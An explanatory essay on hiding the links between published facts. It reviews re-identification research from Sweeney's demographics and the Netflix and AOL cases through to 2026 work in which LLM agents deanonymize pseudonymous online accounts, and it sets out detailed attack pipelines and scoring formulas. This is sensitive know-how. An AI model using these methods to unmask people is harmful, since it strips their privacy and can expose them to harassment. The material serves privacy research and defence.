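# Deliberate decontextualization as a defence against AI-driven inference and aggregation

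## What does it mean to withhold context?

Deliberate decontextualization means releasing facts about people, organisations or things while withholding the links between those facts. For example, an architect might put a floor plan in a portfolio without the address, or a consultancy might name its customers on one web page and describe its projects, without names, on another. The publisher keeps most of the benefit of publishing and relies on readers being unable or unwilling to reconnect the facts. This has become riskier because some language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, can now search the web, compare what they find and reason about it with little human help.

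"Deliberate decontextualization" is not an established term, but researchers have worked on the same problem under other names. Re-identification means working out which person or thing a record refers to after someone has removed its identifiers. Inference control means trying to stop database users from deducing information they are not allowed to see. Lawyers and intelligence officials speak of the mosaic effect, in which fragments that are harmless individually reveal something sensitive when combined. Most of the experiments concern people and few concern firms, buildings or designs, so it matters which of these a finding is about.

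### Identities, attributes and links

A hospital that releases patient records without names is hiding identities. An employer that lists its staff but not their salaries is hiding an attribute. A publisher can also hide a link, which is a fact that connects two entities, even when both entities are public. For example, it can show a client and a design without revealing that the design belongs to that client.

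Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues described this last case in a 1996 *NCSC Technical Report* for the US National Computer Security Center, which examined databases whose users hold different security clearances. They pointed out that the names of companies and government agencies are unclassified, but the fact that a particular company is the contractor for a particular agency may be classified. This example is a close precedent for decontextualization. They also gave a more familiar one, in which an employee's name and a salary figure are each unclassified but the pairing is sensitive.

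The salary case shows that whether the withheld context is an identity, an attribute or a link depends on what else is public. If an employer publishes a list of names and a separate list of salaries, the hidden attribute becomes a hidden link. Similarly, a patient record without a name becomes one end of a hidden link once a public register contains the names. This is why research on re-identifying people is relevant to designs and sites. A hidden link can also be easier to guess than a hidden attribute, because an outsider can choose from the published salaries instead of having to estimate one that appears nowhere.

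### An invented engineering firm

Suppose an engineering firm designs cooling plant for industrial buildings. Its website lists forty clients. A trade magazine prints one of its design drawings, from which the firm has deleted the title block, the corner panel that names the client and the place. The firm also advertises on a job board for a site engineer in a named town. It withholds only which client, site and design belong together. It may have promised the client to keep this private, or it may not want a burglar to know which building the drawing shows.

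Each of the firm's projects can be written as a triple (*c*, *d*, *s*) of client, design and site. By publishing clients, designs and sites separately, the firm reveals the members of each set but not which combinations are real. Over a few years it might name forty clients, print twenty drawings and advertise in five towns. That makes 40 × 20 × 5 = 4,000 possible triples, and the lists alone don't make any triple more likely than another.

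A reader chooses between possible ways of linking the fragments by bringing in constraints. The drawing shows a cooling load that only a cold store or a data centre would need, and six of the forty clients run such buildings. A business directory shows that one of the six has premises in the town from the advertisement. The reader can now make a good guess that the drawing belongs with that client and town, though none of the fragments stated this. The guess relies on auxiliary information, meaning whatever the reader already knew or could look up beyond the release itself. Here that was what a large cooling load implies and where the clients operate, neither of which the firm controlled.

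The guess could still be wrong, since the firm might be hiring for some other job in the same town. Ashby and colleagues distinguish three kinds of "inference channel", or route from visible data to protected data. A deductive channel allows a formal proof. An abductive channel allows a proof given certain further assumptions. A probabilistic channel exists when the likelihood of a forbidden inference is higher than the data owner accepts. The engineering firm has at least a probabilistic channel, which is bad enough for most purposes because a competitor or a burglar can act on a likely answer.

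Ashby and colleagues also list what people draw inferences from: the data itself, the existence or absence of data, data that disappears or changes over time, specialised knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. If the firm drops a client from its list in the same month as it drops a drawing from its portfolio, the timing is evidence that the two are connected. Many database researchers of the period made what they called a closed-world assumption and ignored everything outside the database. That assumption does not help a firm that publishes on the open web, and Ashby and colleagues objected to it because a real adversary would use outside material too.

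### Accumulation and association

Governments have had to turn this into rules because they hold large stores of documents that are individually unremarkable. The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* (2023), written for the security advisers of public bodies and revised in its treatment of aggregation in August 2024, defines aggregation as combining data points within one data set or across several. This can happen through accumulation, which depends on volume, as when someone collects two hundred of the engineering firm's drawings and learns its habits, such as its preferred suppliers and usual safety margins. It can also happen through association, which depends on links, as when someone connects one drawing to one town and one client.

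Decontextualization defends against association but does little about accumulation. A publisher who feels safe because the links are missing may release more fragments than before. Each additional fragment can serve as a constraint like those the reader used on the drawing, so accumulation makes association easier.

British officials classify information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. The UK government says that combining data does not usually change the classification of the components, but that a new piece or set of data that arises from associations "may need to be classified at a higher level". Officials should not usually have to classify a whole data set higher than its parts, so that they can keep sharing each part at its own level. This comes close to an official statement of the logic behind decontextualization, in which the parts circulate freely and the connections between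 them are protected. The government also warns that relationships between data points can make a combined set more useful than the sum of its parts, even when nobody intended this, and that hostile actors can draw what it calls "latent intelligence" from the set. Combining sources can also identify individuals by accident, even when no single source contains personal data.

The American rule is narrower than the British guidance, which allows extra protective measures for bulk alone. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items. The engineering firm's three fragments would meet the second condition, since none of them contains the link. The standards for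 classification would be harder to meet, because disclosure would have to threaten damage to national security, and the order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. Such a rule might cover a firm designing cooling plant for a defence ministry, but it would not cover one working for a supermarket.

President Obama signed that order in December 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the US government, wrote in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that it defines the current rules. The clause on compilations is older, since the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, quoted identical wording in 2008 from the preceding order, 13292.

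Someone has to decide when a combination reveals something new. Under the eCFR's *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, an official applies existing guidance if it already covers the combination. If the compilation reveals a new aspect of the information, the official must refer it to someone with the authority to classify information in the first place. The Federation of American Scientists called this area disputed and open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification. The criticism is fair, and it applies to the engineering firm as much as to a navy, because deciding whether three fragments reveal a link requires predicting what some reader will know and how hard that reader will try.

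### Who puts the pieces together

Deleting the title block works better against some readers than others. It is a complete defence against a casual reader of the trade magazine, who sees the drawing, perhaps remembers the firm's name, and turns the page.

Skilled investigators, such as journalists, competitors' analysts and intelligence officers, know which registers to consult and will spend days on a question if the answer is worth it. They have always been able to do what the reader in the example did, but there are few of them and their time is expensive.

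A language model without tools has only the text in front of it and its parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training. Given the drawing and the client list, it may infer the type of building and recall which clients run buildings of that type. It cannot look up last week's job advertisement, and its training data may have included little or nothing about a small local company.

An agent, a language model that takes several steps by itself and uses tools such as web search, can do the looking up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a description of a person drawn from pseudonymous online posts, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and asked them to identify the person. The agents searched the web, checked sources against one another and either named somebody or abstained. The researchers judged that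 such agents rely on the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, at a much lower cost. The subjects were individuals, who leave a different kind of trail from a cold store.

The last aggregator is inside the organisation. Many firms give staff an AI assistant that can read internal files, and the engineering firm's files include the contract that names client, site and design together. The assistant may not have to infer the link, because it can retrieve it. In 1996, Ashby and colleagues made a similar distinction between operations security, which tries to keep external adversaries from deducing secrets from harmless indicators, and their own subject, the authorised database user who deduces more than the authorisation covers. Deleting a title block is an operations security measure and has no effect on what authorised users can deduce.

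### Practical obscurity

Decontextualization makes a link laborious to recover, but seldom impossible. The resulting protection is usually called practical obscurity, meaning that public information stays effectively private because finding and combining it takes too much work.

The phrase "practical obscurity" owes its standing to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. The requesters had used the Freedom of Information Act to seek the FBI's criminal-history summary, or rap sheet, on a man named Charles Medico. They argued that the events in a rap sheet had already been public, so his privacy interest in the compilation was close to zero. The Justice Department answered that the "practical obscurity" of rap sheets was worth protecting, and the Court agreed. It saw "a vast difference" between the records that a diligent search of courthouses,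 county archives and police stations across the country might turn up and a computerised summary held in one place. It also noted that the government had spent money compiling and indexing the files, which it would hardly have done if the items had been freely available. A compilation, the Court wrote, can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The case concerned one person's criminal record and the reading of one statute, but its reasoning that the effort of gathering information protects privacy also applies to the engineering firm, which was relying on nobody taking the trouble to find its client in a business directory.

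Lermen and colleagues define practical obscurity for anonymous accounts as the assumption that unmasking people is possible in theory but too costly to carry out broadly. Prominent targets could never count on obscurity, since someone would pay to investigate them. Most of its value lay in protecting the many unremarkable targets, and that protection was already weakening before language models became good at searching. Data brokers gather personal details from public records, purchases and location data and sell the resulting dossiers. Sharma, Kadri and Adler (2026), in *Brokering Safety*, describe the industry as making its money by removing the practical difficulty of compiling information about people. They describe no comparable trade in dossiers on pumps and cooling plant.

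Researchers use three terms when they measure how much obscurity remains. The candidate set is the group of people, sites or clients that still fit everything the attacker knows. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies. Suppose someone goes through the engineering firm's twenty drawings, names a client for ten, abstains on the rest, and is right eight times. Precision is 8/10, or 80 per cent, and recall is 8/20, or 40 per cent. An attacker who guesses only when the evidence is strong will usually have higher precision but lower recall.

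Both figures depend on how the test was set up. A larger candidate set makes the right answer harder to pick out, and the right answer may not be in the set at all. For most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues assumed that every target had a true match among the candidates, which they call the best case for the attacker. If the engineering firm leaves its most sensitive client off the published list, an attacker who works only from that list will be wrong every time about that client's drawings. Recall also gives no credit for narrowing the candidates, although an attacker who has cut forty clients down to two can telephone both.

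## Why can a few harmless fragments identify one person?

People are easier to study than buildings or designs, because they leave traces in many records and researchers can often check whether they identified the right person. Each fact rules out some candidates, as it did for the engineering firm's drawing, and facts that each fit thousands of people may together fit only one.

### Counting in bits

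A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely candidates. Picking one person out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 28.3 for the 340 million people in the United States. Learning a fact shared by a fraction *p* of the population supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits. Sex supplies about 1 bit. A full date of birth supplies about 14.8, because 365 days in each of some 79 years make nearly 29,000 dates. A five-digit postal code, or ZIP code, supplies about 15, because the country has roughly 33,000 of them. The bits from independent facts add up, and these three total 30.8, which is 2.5 more than needed to identify one person.

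Sex, birth date and ZIP code allow about 1.9 billion combinations. If 340 million people were spread across these at random, each would share a combination with 0.18 others on average, and about 84 per cent would have one to themselves. The rest would share one, even though there are more combinations than people.

ZIP codes vary in population, which lowers the average information they reveal. A resident of a ZIP code with 100,000 inhabitants reveals 11.7 bits by naming it, while a resident of one with 340 reveals almost 20. Far more people live in the populous codes, so the average is below 15 bits. Correlation between facts also lowers the total. Women live longer than men, so a birth date in the 1930s already suggests a woman, and adding a full bit for her sex counts some of that information twice. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, the mathematician John Cook puts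 the total at 29.7 bits and warns that his sum treats sex and age as independent.

Identifying the engineering firm's client required much less information, because picking one client from a published list of forty takes only 5.3 bits. The cooling load narrowed the list to six, which provided 2.7 bits, and the town provided the remaining 2.6.

### Sweeney's estimate and Golle's recalculation

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the best-known measurement of this kind, Sweeney (2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that sex, full birth date and ZIP code were likely to single out 87 per cent of Americans (216 million of 248 million). The figure was 53 per cent with town in place of ZIP code, and 18 per cent with county.

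Her census tables gave the number of residents in each age band of each ZIP code, but not their birth dates. She therefore compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The band from 19 to 24 covers six years, which allows 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. This rule overestimates uniqueness, because people start to share combinations long before the group reaches that size. If 4,380 people were assigned combinations at random, only about 37 per cent would have one that nobody else shared.

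Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, instead calculated how many people should be the only ones with their combination of sex, date of birth and ZIP code. The 2000 census gives the number *n* of people of each sex and year of age in a ZIP code. If births fall evenly over the year, the expected number in such a group who share a birthday with nobody else in it is *n*(364/365)^(*n*−1). In a group of 200, the median size for people under 50, that is 58 per cent of the members. Over the whole population, Golle found 63 per cent unique in 2000 and 61 per cent in 1990. He lacked the details of Sweeney's method, so he could not be certain why her figure was so much higher, but he suspected the coarse age bands in the 1990 data. Her counting rule probably also contributed.

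The amount of detail in the release matters more than the choice between the two estimates, as Golle's figures for 2000 make plain:

| Released along with sex | Unique, if only the county is known | Unique, if the ZIP code is known |
|---|---|---|
| Complete birth date | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Birth month and year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Birth year alone | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Leaving out the day and month of birth removes about 8.5 bits of identifying information, which is enough to hide almost everyone. But the protection is uneven, because the share of people with a unique combination of full birth date and ZIP code rises quickly after age 50, and students in university towns are the best hidden.

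A unique combination of details identifies a person only when a second source links it to a name. In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2009), the law professor Paul Ohm recounts how Sweeney found such a link as a graduate student in the 1990s. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers the hospital records of state employees, with names and addresses deleted but sex, birth date and ZIP code intact. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that the records were safe. Sweeney knew that he lived in Cambridge, and she bought the city's voter list, which had about 54,000 names, for twenty dollars. Six voters shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. This allowed her to identify Weld's hospital records, which she sent to him.

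Such lists are incomplete, so attackers can name only some of the people whose details are unique. In *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) describes a later test in which Sweeney's team tried to identify volunteers who had published their DNA without their names. Of the 579 who had given all three facts, the team named 241, or 42 per cent. The project that held the volunteers' real names confirmed that 97 per cent of the matches were correct, counting nicknames.

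### Four places and times

Records of movement are more revealing than a birth date because they contain so many entries. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, which showed the nearest antenna and the hour whenever a phone was in use. Four of these entries, chosen at random, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. A colleague who remembers where and when they met someone on four occasions has about the same amount of information.

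De Montjoye and colleagues then coarsened the records by merging neighbouring antennas and lengthening the time windows. Uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution, so a publisher would have to destroy a great deal of detail to gain a little anonymity. In Golle's table, by contrast, deleting the day and month of birth eliminated almost all unique identification, because a birth date is one fact and coarsening it removes most of what it reveals. A movement trace contains hundreds of facts, so an attacker can make up for the vagueness of each by using several.

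Adding more people to a data set does not protect them much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) studied three months of data on a million people. With three known points, the share of people who were unique fell from 98 per cent among 100,000 people to 93 per cent among a million. With two points, 69 per cent of the million were still unique. The figures vary between populations. In Shenzhen, China, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people, and that further points raised this only to about 80 per cent. People who seldom use their phones leave fewer points to match.

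### The Netflix attack

These figures all assume that the attacker's facts are correct. In practice those facts often contain mistakes, and the attack on the Netflix data became famous partly because it worked despite them. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. It had removed everything that identified customers, and it told contestants that they probably could not reliably find even their own records, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

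Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, started from an attacker who knows a few films that somebody has rated, with approximate stars and dates. The attacker compares this short list with every record in the release and gives each record a score:

score = Σ *w* × (e^(−|difference in stars|/1.5) + e^(−|difference in days|/30)), where *w* = 1/log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

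The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. The weight *w* is larger for obscure films because having seen one narrows the set of possible people far more than having seen a blockbuster. The exponentials allow for errors. Perfect agreement counts as 1, and a wrong date or rating lowers the score gradually without disqualifying the record.

The attacker then divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and abstains if the result is below 1.5. This matters because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the best-scoring record may belong to someone other than the target. In that case, other records will usually score nearly as high.

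Suppose the attacker has heard a colleague talk about two popular films and one obscure one. The table compares the colleague's true record with a stranger's record, which matches the attacker's notes exactly on the two popular films. The weights use natural logarithms.

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Errors in the attacker's notes on the colleague | Colleague's score | Stranger's score |
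|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular film A | 200,000 | 0.082 | 10 days | 0.141 | 0.164 |
| Popular film B | 100,000 | 0.087 | 1 star, 14 days | 0.099 | 0.174 |
| Obscure film C | 50 | 0.256 | 3 days | 0.487 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.727 | 0.338 |

The colleague has the highest score despite three wrong dates and a wrong rating. If the stranger is second and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.04, the gap is 0.389/0.04, or nearly ten standard deviations, so the attacker accepts the match. Without film C, the colleague scores only 0.240, less than the stranger. But many people rated both popular films at about the same time, so several would score almost as high as the stranger. The gap would be tiny, and the attacker would abstain instead of naming the wrong person.

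On the real data, eight ratings with dates were enough to identify 99 per cent of records, even when two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were up to fourteen days out. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days identified 68 per cent, and left the attacker needing about 3 more bits of information on average to identify a record, compared with 19 at the start. Without any dates, someone who knew six out of eight films from outside the 500 most-rated could identify 84 per cent of subscribers. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, the algorithm usually detected that the record was missing.

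They had less evidence about real strangers. They looked in the Netflix data for a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a site where many people publicly review films under their own names. Two of them matched, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly all the others had gaps of no more than 2. No one could confirm the two matches, and the sample doesn't show how many IMDb users an attacker could find. But if the matches are right, someone who publicly reviewed a few films also exposed private ratings that hinted at political and religious views.

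Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a general bound that explains why being in a large dataset offers so little protection. If a wrong record matches a randomly chosen fact about the target less than half the time, its chance of matching *m* facts is below 1/2^*m*. Among *N* records, the expected number of wrong matches is therefore below *N*/2^*m*. With 480,189 records, 26 facts bring that number below 0.01, and doubling the number of subscribers requires only one more fact. Real attacks need far fewer facts because a single rare film can rule out almost everyone.

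Lermen and colleagues adapted the scoring rule as a baseline for their experiments with language models. Their version multiplies the agreement on star ratings by the agreement on dates, whereas the original adds them. It also divides by the total weight of the films that either person has rated, so that people who have rated many films don't match everyone. The rule had to tolerate errors because a model had guessed the ratings and dates from Reddit comments.

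### A search log with nothing to match

The Netflix attack needed a list of facts about a known person, but sometimes the released data contains such facts itself. This happened in August 2006, when the internet company America Online (AOL) published three months of search queries for researchers, twenty million in all, from 650,000 users. AOL had replaced usernames with numbers but kept the same number for each user, so that researchers could follow a person's searches over time.

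*New York Times* reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller identified one of the users whose searches AOL had released, after some bloggers had defended the release because nobody had yet been identified. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision of the same county, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. They also included "numb fingers" and other queries she probably would not have wanted published. Ohm recounts that AOL dismissed the researcher responsible and his supervisor, and that its chief technology officer resigned.

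The reporters worked out from the queries what kind of person would type them, then went looking for her, with no second table of records to join to the first. That took judgement and some legwork, which is why only a few AOL users were ever named in public. In 2026 researchers gave both the AOL and the Netflix data to AI agents.

AOL withheld users' names but kept the same number on all of each user's queries. Each query on its own was close to harmless, since plenty of people want a landscaper in Lilburn, but the shared number let readers combine the queries into a profile. If AOL had published the queries in random order without numbers, the reporters could not have gathered the clues, but researchers would also have been unable to study how people search over time. An engineering firm creates the same risk when it labels its anonymous drawings "Client 7" throughout a portfolio, because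 the label shows readers which drawings belong together.

### k-anonymity

The standard defence for tables goes back to 1998, when Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity. The publisher first decides which columns an outsider might know, such as sex, birth date and ZIP code, which together are called a quasi-identifier. The publisher then blurs or deletes values until every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on those columns. For example, the ZIP codes 91010, 91011 and 91012 might all become 9101*, and incomes of $80,000, $105,000 and $125,000 might become "$75,000 to $150,000". Anyone who looks up a known person then finds at least *k* candidates.

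This fails if all *k* candidates have the same diagnosis, because the attacker then learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is the right one. Refinements such as ℓ-diversity, which requires variety within each group, address that. Deciding which columns count as quasi-identifiers is harder. Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed out that anything an attacker knows about a person becomes an identifier for that person. A colleague might know about a film and a neighbour about a hospital visit, and no publisher can list all such facts in advance. In the engineering firm's drawing, the revealing detail was a cooling load.

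Treating every column as a quasi-identifier does not generally make data safe to publish, as Cohen (2022) proved in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*. Defenders of the method had assumed it would be safe when there were few enough columns for it to seem workable. With thousands of films, as in the Netflix data, the method would also ruin the data. Most subscribers had no close match in the whole release, so making records identical would mean deleting nearly everything.

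The proof relies on the publisher's wish to keep the data useful. Suppose a table records whether people are old and whether they are rich, and the publisher blanks out cells until every row matches at least one other. Two of the rows read "age hidden, not rich". If both people were old, the publisher could have left "old" in both rows and they would still have matched. The same is true if both were young. So a publisher who hides no more than necessary must be hiding one old person and one young one. The reader can then fill in the blanks, and the two rows no longer match.

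Cohen showed that for some kinds of data this reasoning undoes much of the protection from any method that blurs values along fixed steps (such as city, country, continent) and hides as little as possible. In one construction, the attacker recovers three eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records, with probability close to 1. Cohen designed the data to suit the attack, did not test the attack on real anonymization software, and knew of no common package that guarantees minimal hiding. The theorem therefore disproves a general guarantee but gives little evidence of how often real releases fail.

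Cohen's attack used real data, the records of 476,532 students that Harvard and MIT had published from their online courses on the platform EdX. To comply with FERPA, the US law on educational records, the universities had made the data 5-anonymous, with advice from their lawyers and oversight by professors who were privacy experts. But they had done so separately for each of 17 quasi-identifiers. One was the list of courses a student took. The other 16 each combined sex, birth year and country with enrolment and the number of forum posts in one course.

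Cohen was the first to check the combinations together, and found that 33,925 students, or 7.1 per cent, appeared unique. Some only looked unique because other students had left their sex, birth year or education blank. After allowing for this, 9,125 students, or 1.9 per cent, were still unique. Forum posts alone singled out 120 students. Each count was harmless by itself, but a classmate who had taken several courses with someone could combine them.

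Cohen then looked for real names. Students often list the courses they have passed on LinkedIn, and a one-month subscription with better search tools cost $119.95. Cohen searched by hand for 135 students whose certificates, with at most one other detail, made them unique, and identified three. The EdX data disclosed that all three had enrolled in a course they did not complete, which their LinkedIn profiles did not show. An ethics board had forbidden contact with the students, so Cohen could not confirm the matches and estimated the confidence in each at 90 to 95 per cent. Three is a small share of the 135, although a more expensive account would have shown more profiles. The EdX case is good evidence that expert anonymization can fail for particular people, but weaker evidence that an attacker could identify most of the students.

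### Ohm's argument and a reply

Ohm used the earlier attacks to argue that American and European privacy laws rested on a deeply flawed assumption. They exempted anonymized data because they assumed that deleting identifiers worked. He wrote that "Data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". If a hospital deletes birth date, sex and ZIP code from its records, it protects the patients but leaves researchers with little to study. He also argued that harm accumulates, because each successful re-identification gives the attacker more auxiliary information for the next one, so even a leak of film ratings can matter later. He wanted regulators to stop relying on lists of identifying fields, to weigh the risks of each release, including who would receive the data and why, and sometimes to restrict the flow of information.

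Khaled El Emam and other defenders of anonymization objected that the data in the famous attacks had not been properly anonymized. They saw no convincing evidence of real-world failure where a statistical expert had followed existing standards. Some added that re-identification takes rare skills, so the public should not worry much that computer scientists can do it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* made a milder version of the point, calling Sweeney's work important but denying that it was an indictment of the whole practice.

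The objection holds in some cases. AOL and the Massachusetts agency had removed little more than names. Golle's table also shows that replacing a birth date with a birth year can reduce the share of unique people from 63.3 to 0.2 per cent, which protects against someone who knows only those facts. Ohm's "perfectly" is a demanding standard, and an imperfectly anonymous release can still be worth making. But Cohen chose the EdX data because experts had prepared it under a strict law, and still identified students in it.

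Much of the disagreement is over how many facts an outsider can collect about each person. A publisher can blur three or four facts and keep a useful table, but with dozens of facts, such as courses, films or movements, blurring them enough to hide everyone destroys most of the value. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise, so publishers don't have to guess what outsiders know, but the output no longer corresponds row by row to real people. The weakest part of the defence is the claim that identifying people takes rare skills. Barbaro and Zeller were reporters, and Cohen's LinkedIn search needed a cheap subscription and patience. The other students were protected mostly by the tedium of looking them up one by one.

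## What have language models changed?

In both Cohen's search for the EdX students and the reporters' search for Thelma Arnold, someone had to read messy records and work out what sort of person had left them, then look for that person among thousands of others. Narayanan and Shmatikov automated the second step, but only for data already in a table of films, star ratings and dates. Forum posts, interviews and chat logs don't come as tables, so anyone who wanted to know who wrote them had to read them.

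### From posts to profiles

Language models first automated the work of reading text for personal details. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer a person's location, occupation and income from posts on online forums, with what Lermen and colleagues describe as high accuracy. This differs from the older worry that a model might memorise personal details during training and repeat them later, because here the model received the posts as input and applied general knowledge to them. Suppose someone complains about late trams, mentions that the schools close in the second week of February, and thinks a certain football club charges too much for season tickets. Anybody who knows about trams, school calendars and football could name the city. Few people know all this for every country, but a large model has learned a good deal of it.

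In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, in which four specialised agents work together to collect attributes such as gender, occupation, health conditions and relationships from a pseudonymous account. They reported that it was 85 to 92 per cent accurate, more than 120 times as fast as human profilers and about a fiftieth of the cost. A profile does not by itself identify a person, so the researchers searched LinkedIn, the professional networking site, by hand to measure how many people fitted each profile.

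### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues automated that step with an attack that has the same structure as the Netflix attack but uses language models at every stage.

In the first stage of the attack, a model reads an account's posts, discards the generic remarks and summarises whatever would distinguish the person from others, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. Narayanan and Shmatikov could skip this stage because Netflix had supplied its data as a table.

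The search stage uses a model to turn each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer can compare one embedding with tens of thousands of others with very little computation, and it keeps the hundred closest candidates. The right person is often among them but not ranked first.

Reasoning then replaces the fixed scoring formula. A cheap model reads the hundred summaries and picks the most likely candidate, or none, and a stronger model examines that pair closely. Lermen and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an invented film. The target gave it seven out of ten and loved a particular actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gave it eight and praised the visuals. Another gave it six and wrote that the same actor carried the film and that the rooftop scene was insane. Both ratings are one point from the target's, so a formula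 that uses only ratings cannot separate the candidates, but a reader of the comments can tell that the second is the closer match.

In the last stage, calibration, the model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a threshold. This serves the same purpose as the 1.5 standard deviations in the Netflix attack.

### Hacker News and LinkedIn

The main test used Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Lermen and colleagues collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them in their Hacker News biographies. They deleted names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News data, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 active ones. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack to use 332 professional attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

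| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning at low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then reasoning at high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At the strictest threshold, the full method found about 445 people and named the wrong account for four or five, while the adapted Netflix attack found one. Another passage of the paper gives 33.0 per cent for what looks like the same test, but the discrepancy hardly matters because both results are far above the Netflix attack's 0.1 per cent.

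The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how well the older method works. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for ratings and dates, and a list of employers and programming languages contains much less information that it can use. It ranked the right account first for 5.1 per cent of people, but its scores were almost no help in telling which of its matches were correct.

The table also shows that the improvement came from adding a model that reads and compares the candidates. At 99 per cent precision, embeddings alone found 4.4 per cent, and adding the model multiplied that by ten. The *New York Times* reporters had done the same kind of reading and comparing with the AOL queries.

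### Few shared details, many candidates

The method did much worse when people left less to compare. In a second test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had commented in both the site's largest film community and a smaller one, and treated the two sets of comments as belonging to different people. They kept only films, estimated ratings and dates, and gave the same extracted data to the language models and to the adapted Netflix attack, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one with LinkedIn. At 99 per cent precision, the Netflix attack identified nobody and the language models identified only 2.8 per cent of users. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places.

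| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

This shows how much easier association becomes as information accumulates. Each extra film is harmless, but a user with ten films is about fifteen times as likely to have their two accounts linked as a user with one. At 90 per cent precision, about half of the heaviest users' accounts were still not linked.

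A larger crowd gives some protection, though it grows slowly. With 1,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, the full method identified 68.3 per cent of the LinkedIn users at 90 per cent precision, and with 89,000 it still identified 55.2 per cent. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

recall (in per cent) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers the attacker's recall by about nine percentage points, compared with about fourteen for embedding search without reasoning. If this trend continued beyond the tested range, recall would be 45 per cent among a million candidates and 27 per cent among a hundred million, so halving the attacker's recall would take a pool more than a thousand times as large as the one tested. No one has measured whether the trend continues. A real pool of a hundred million people would contain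 many more people who closely resemble any given programmer than a pool of 89,000 regular users of one site.

### When the right person isn't there

These tests guaranteed that the right person was somewhere in the pool. A real attacker often can't be sure of that, since many people who write under a pseudonym on one site have no account on the other. Lermen and colleagues write π for the share of targets who do have a match, and calculate

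precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here TPR is recall. FMR is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker names the wrong person. FPIR is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names anyone.

An attack that performs very well in a laboratory can be mostly wrong in use, because its precision depends on how many targets have a match. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 50 per cent of the targets who have a match, and names the wrong person for 2 per cent of targets, whether or not they have one. If every target has a match, its precision is 96 per cent. If one in ten does, precision falls to 71 per cent. If one in a hundred does, it falls to 20 per cent, or about four wrong names for every correct one.

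Attackers can compensate by raising the threshold. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues split long-running Reddit accounts into an earlier and a later part, removed a year of comments in between, and tried to match the parts. The strongest version of the attack matched about a third of 5,000 accounts at 99 per cent precision, with 10,000 candidates to choose from. They then added 5,000 targets that had no match. From the errors on these, they estimated that an attacker could reach 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

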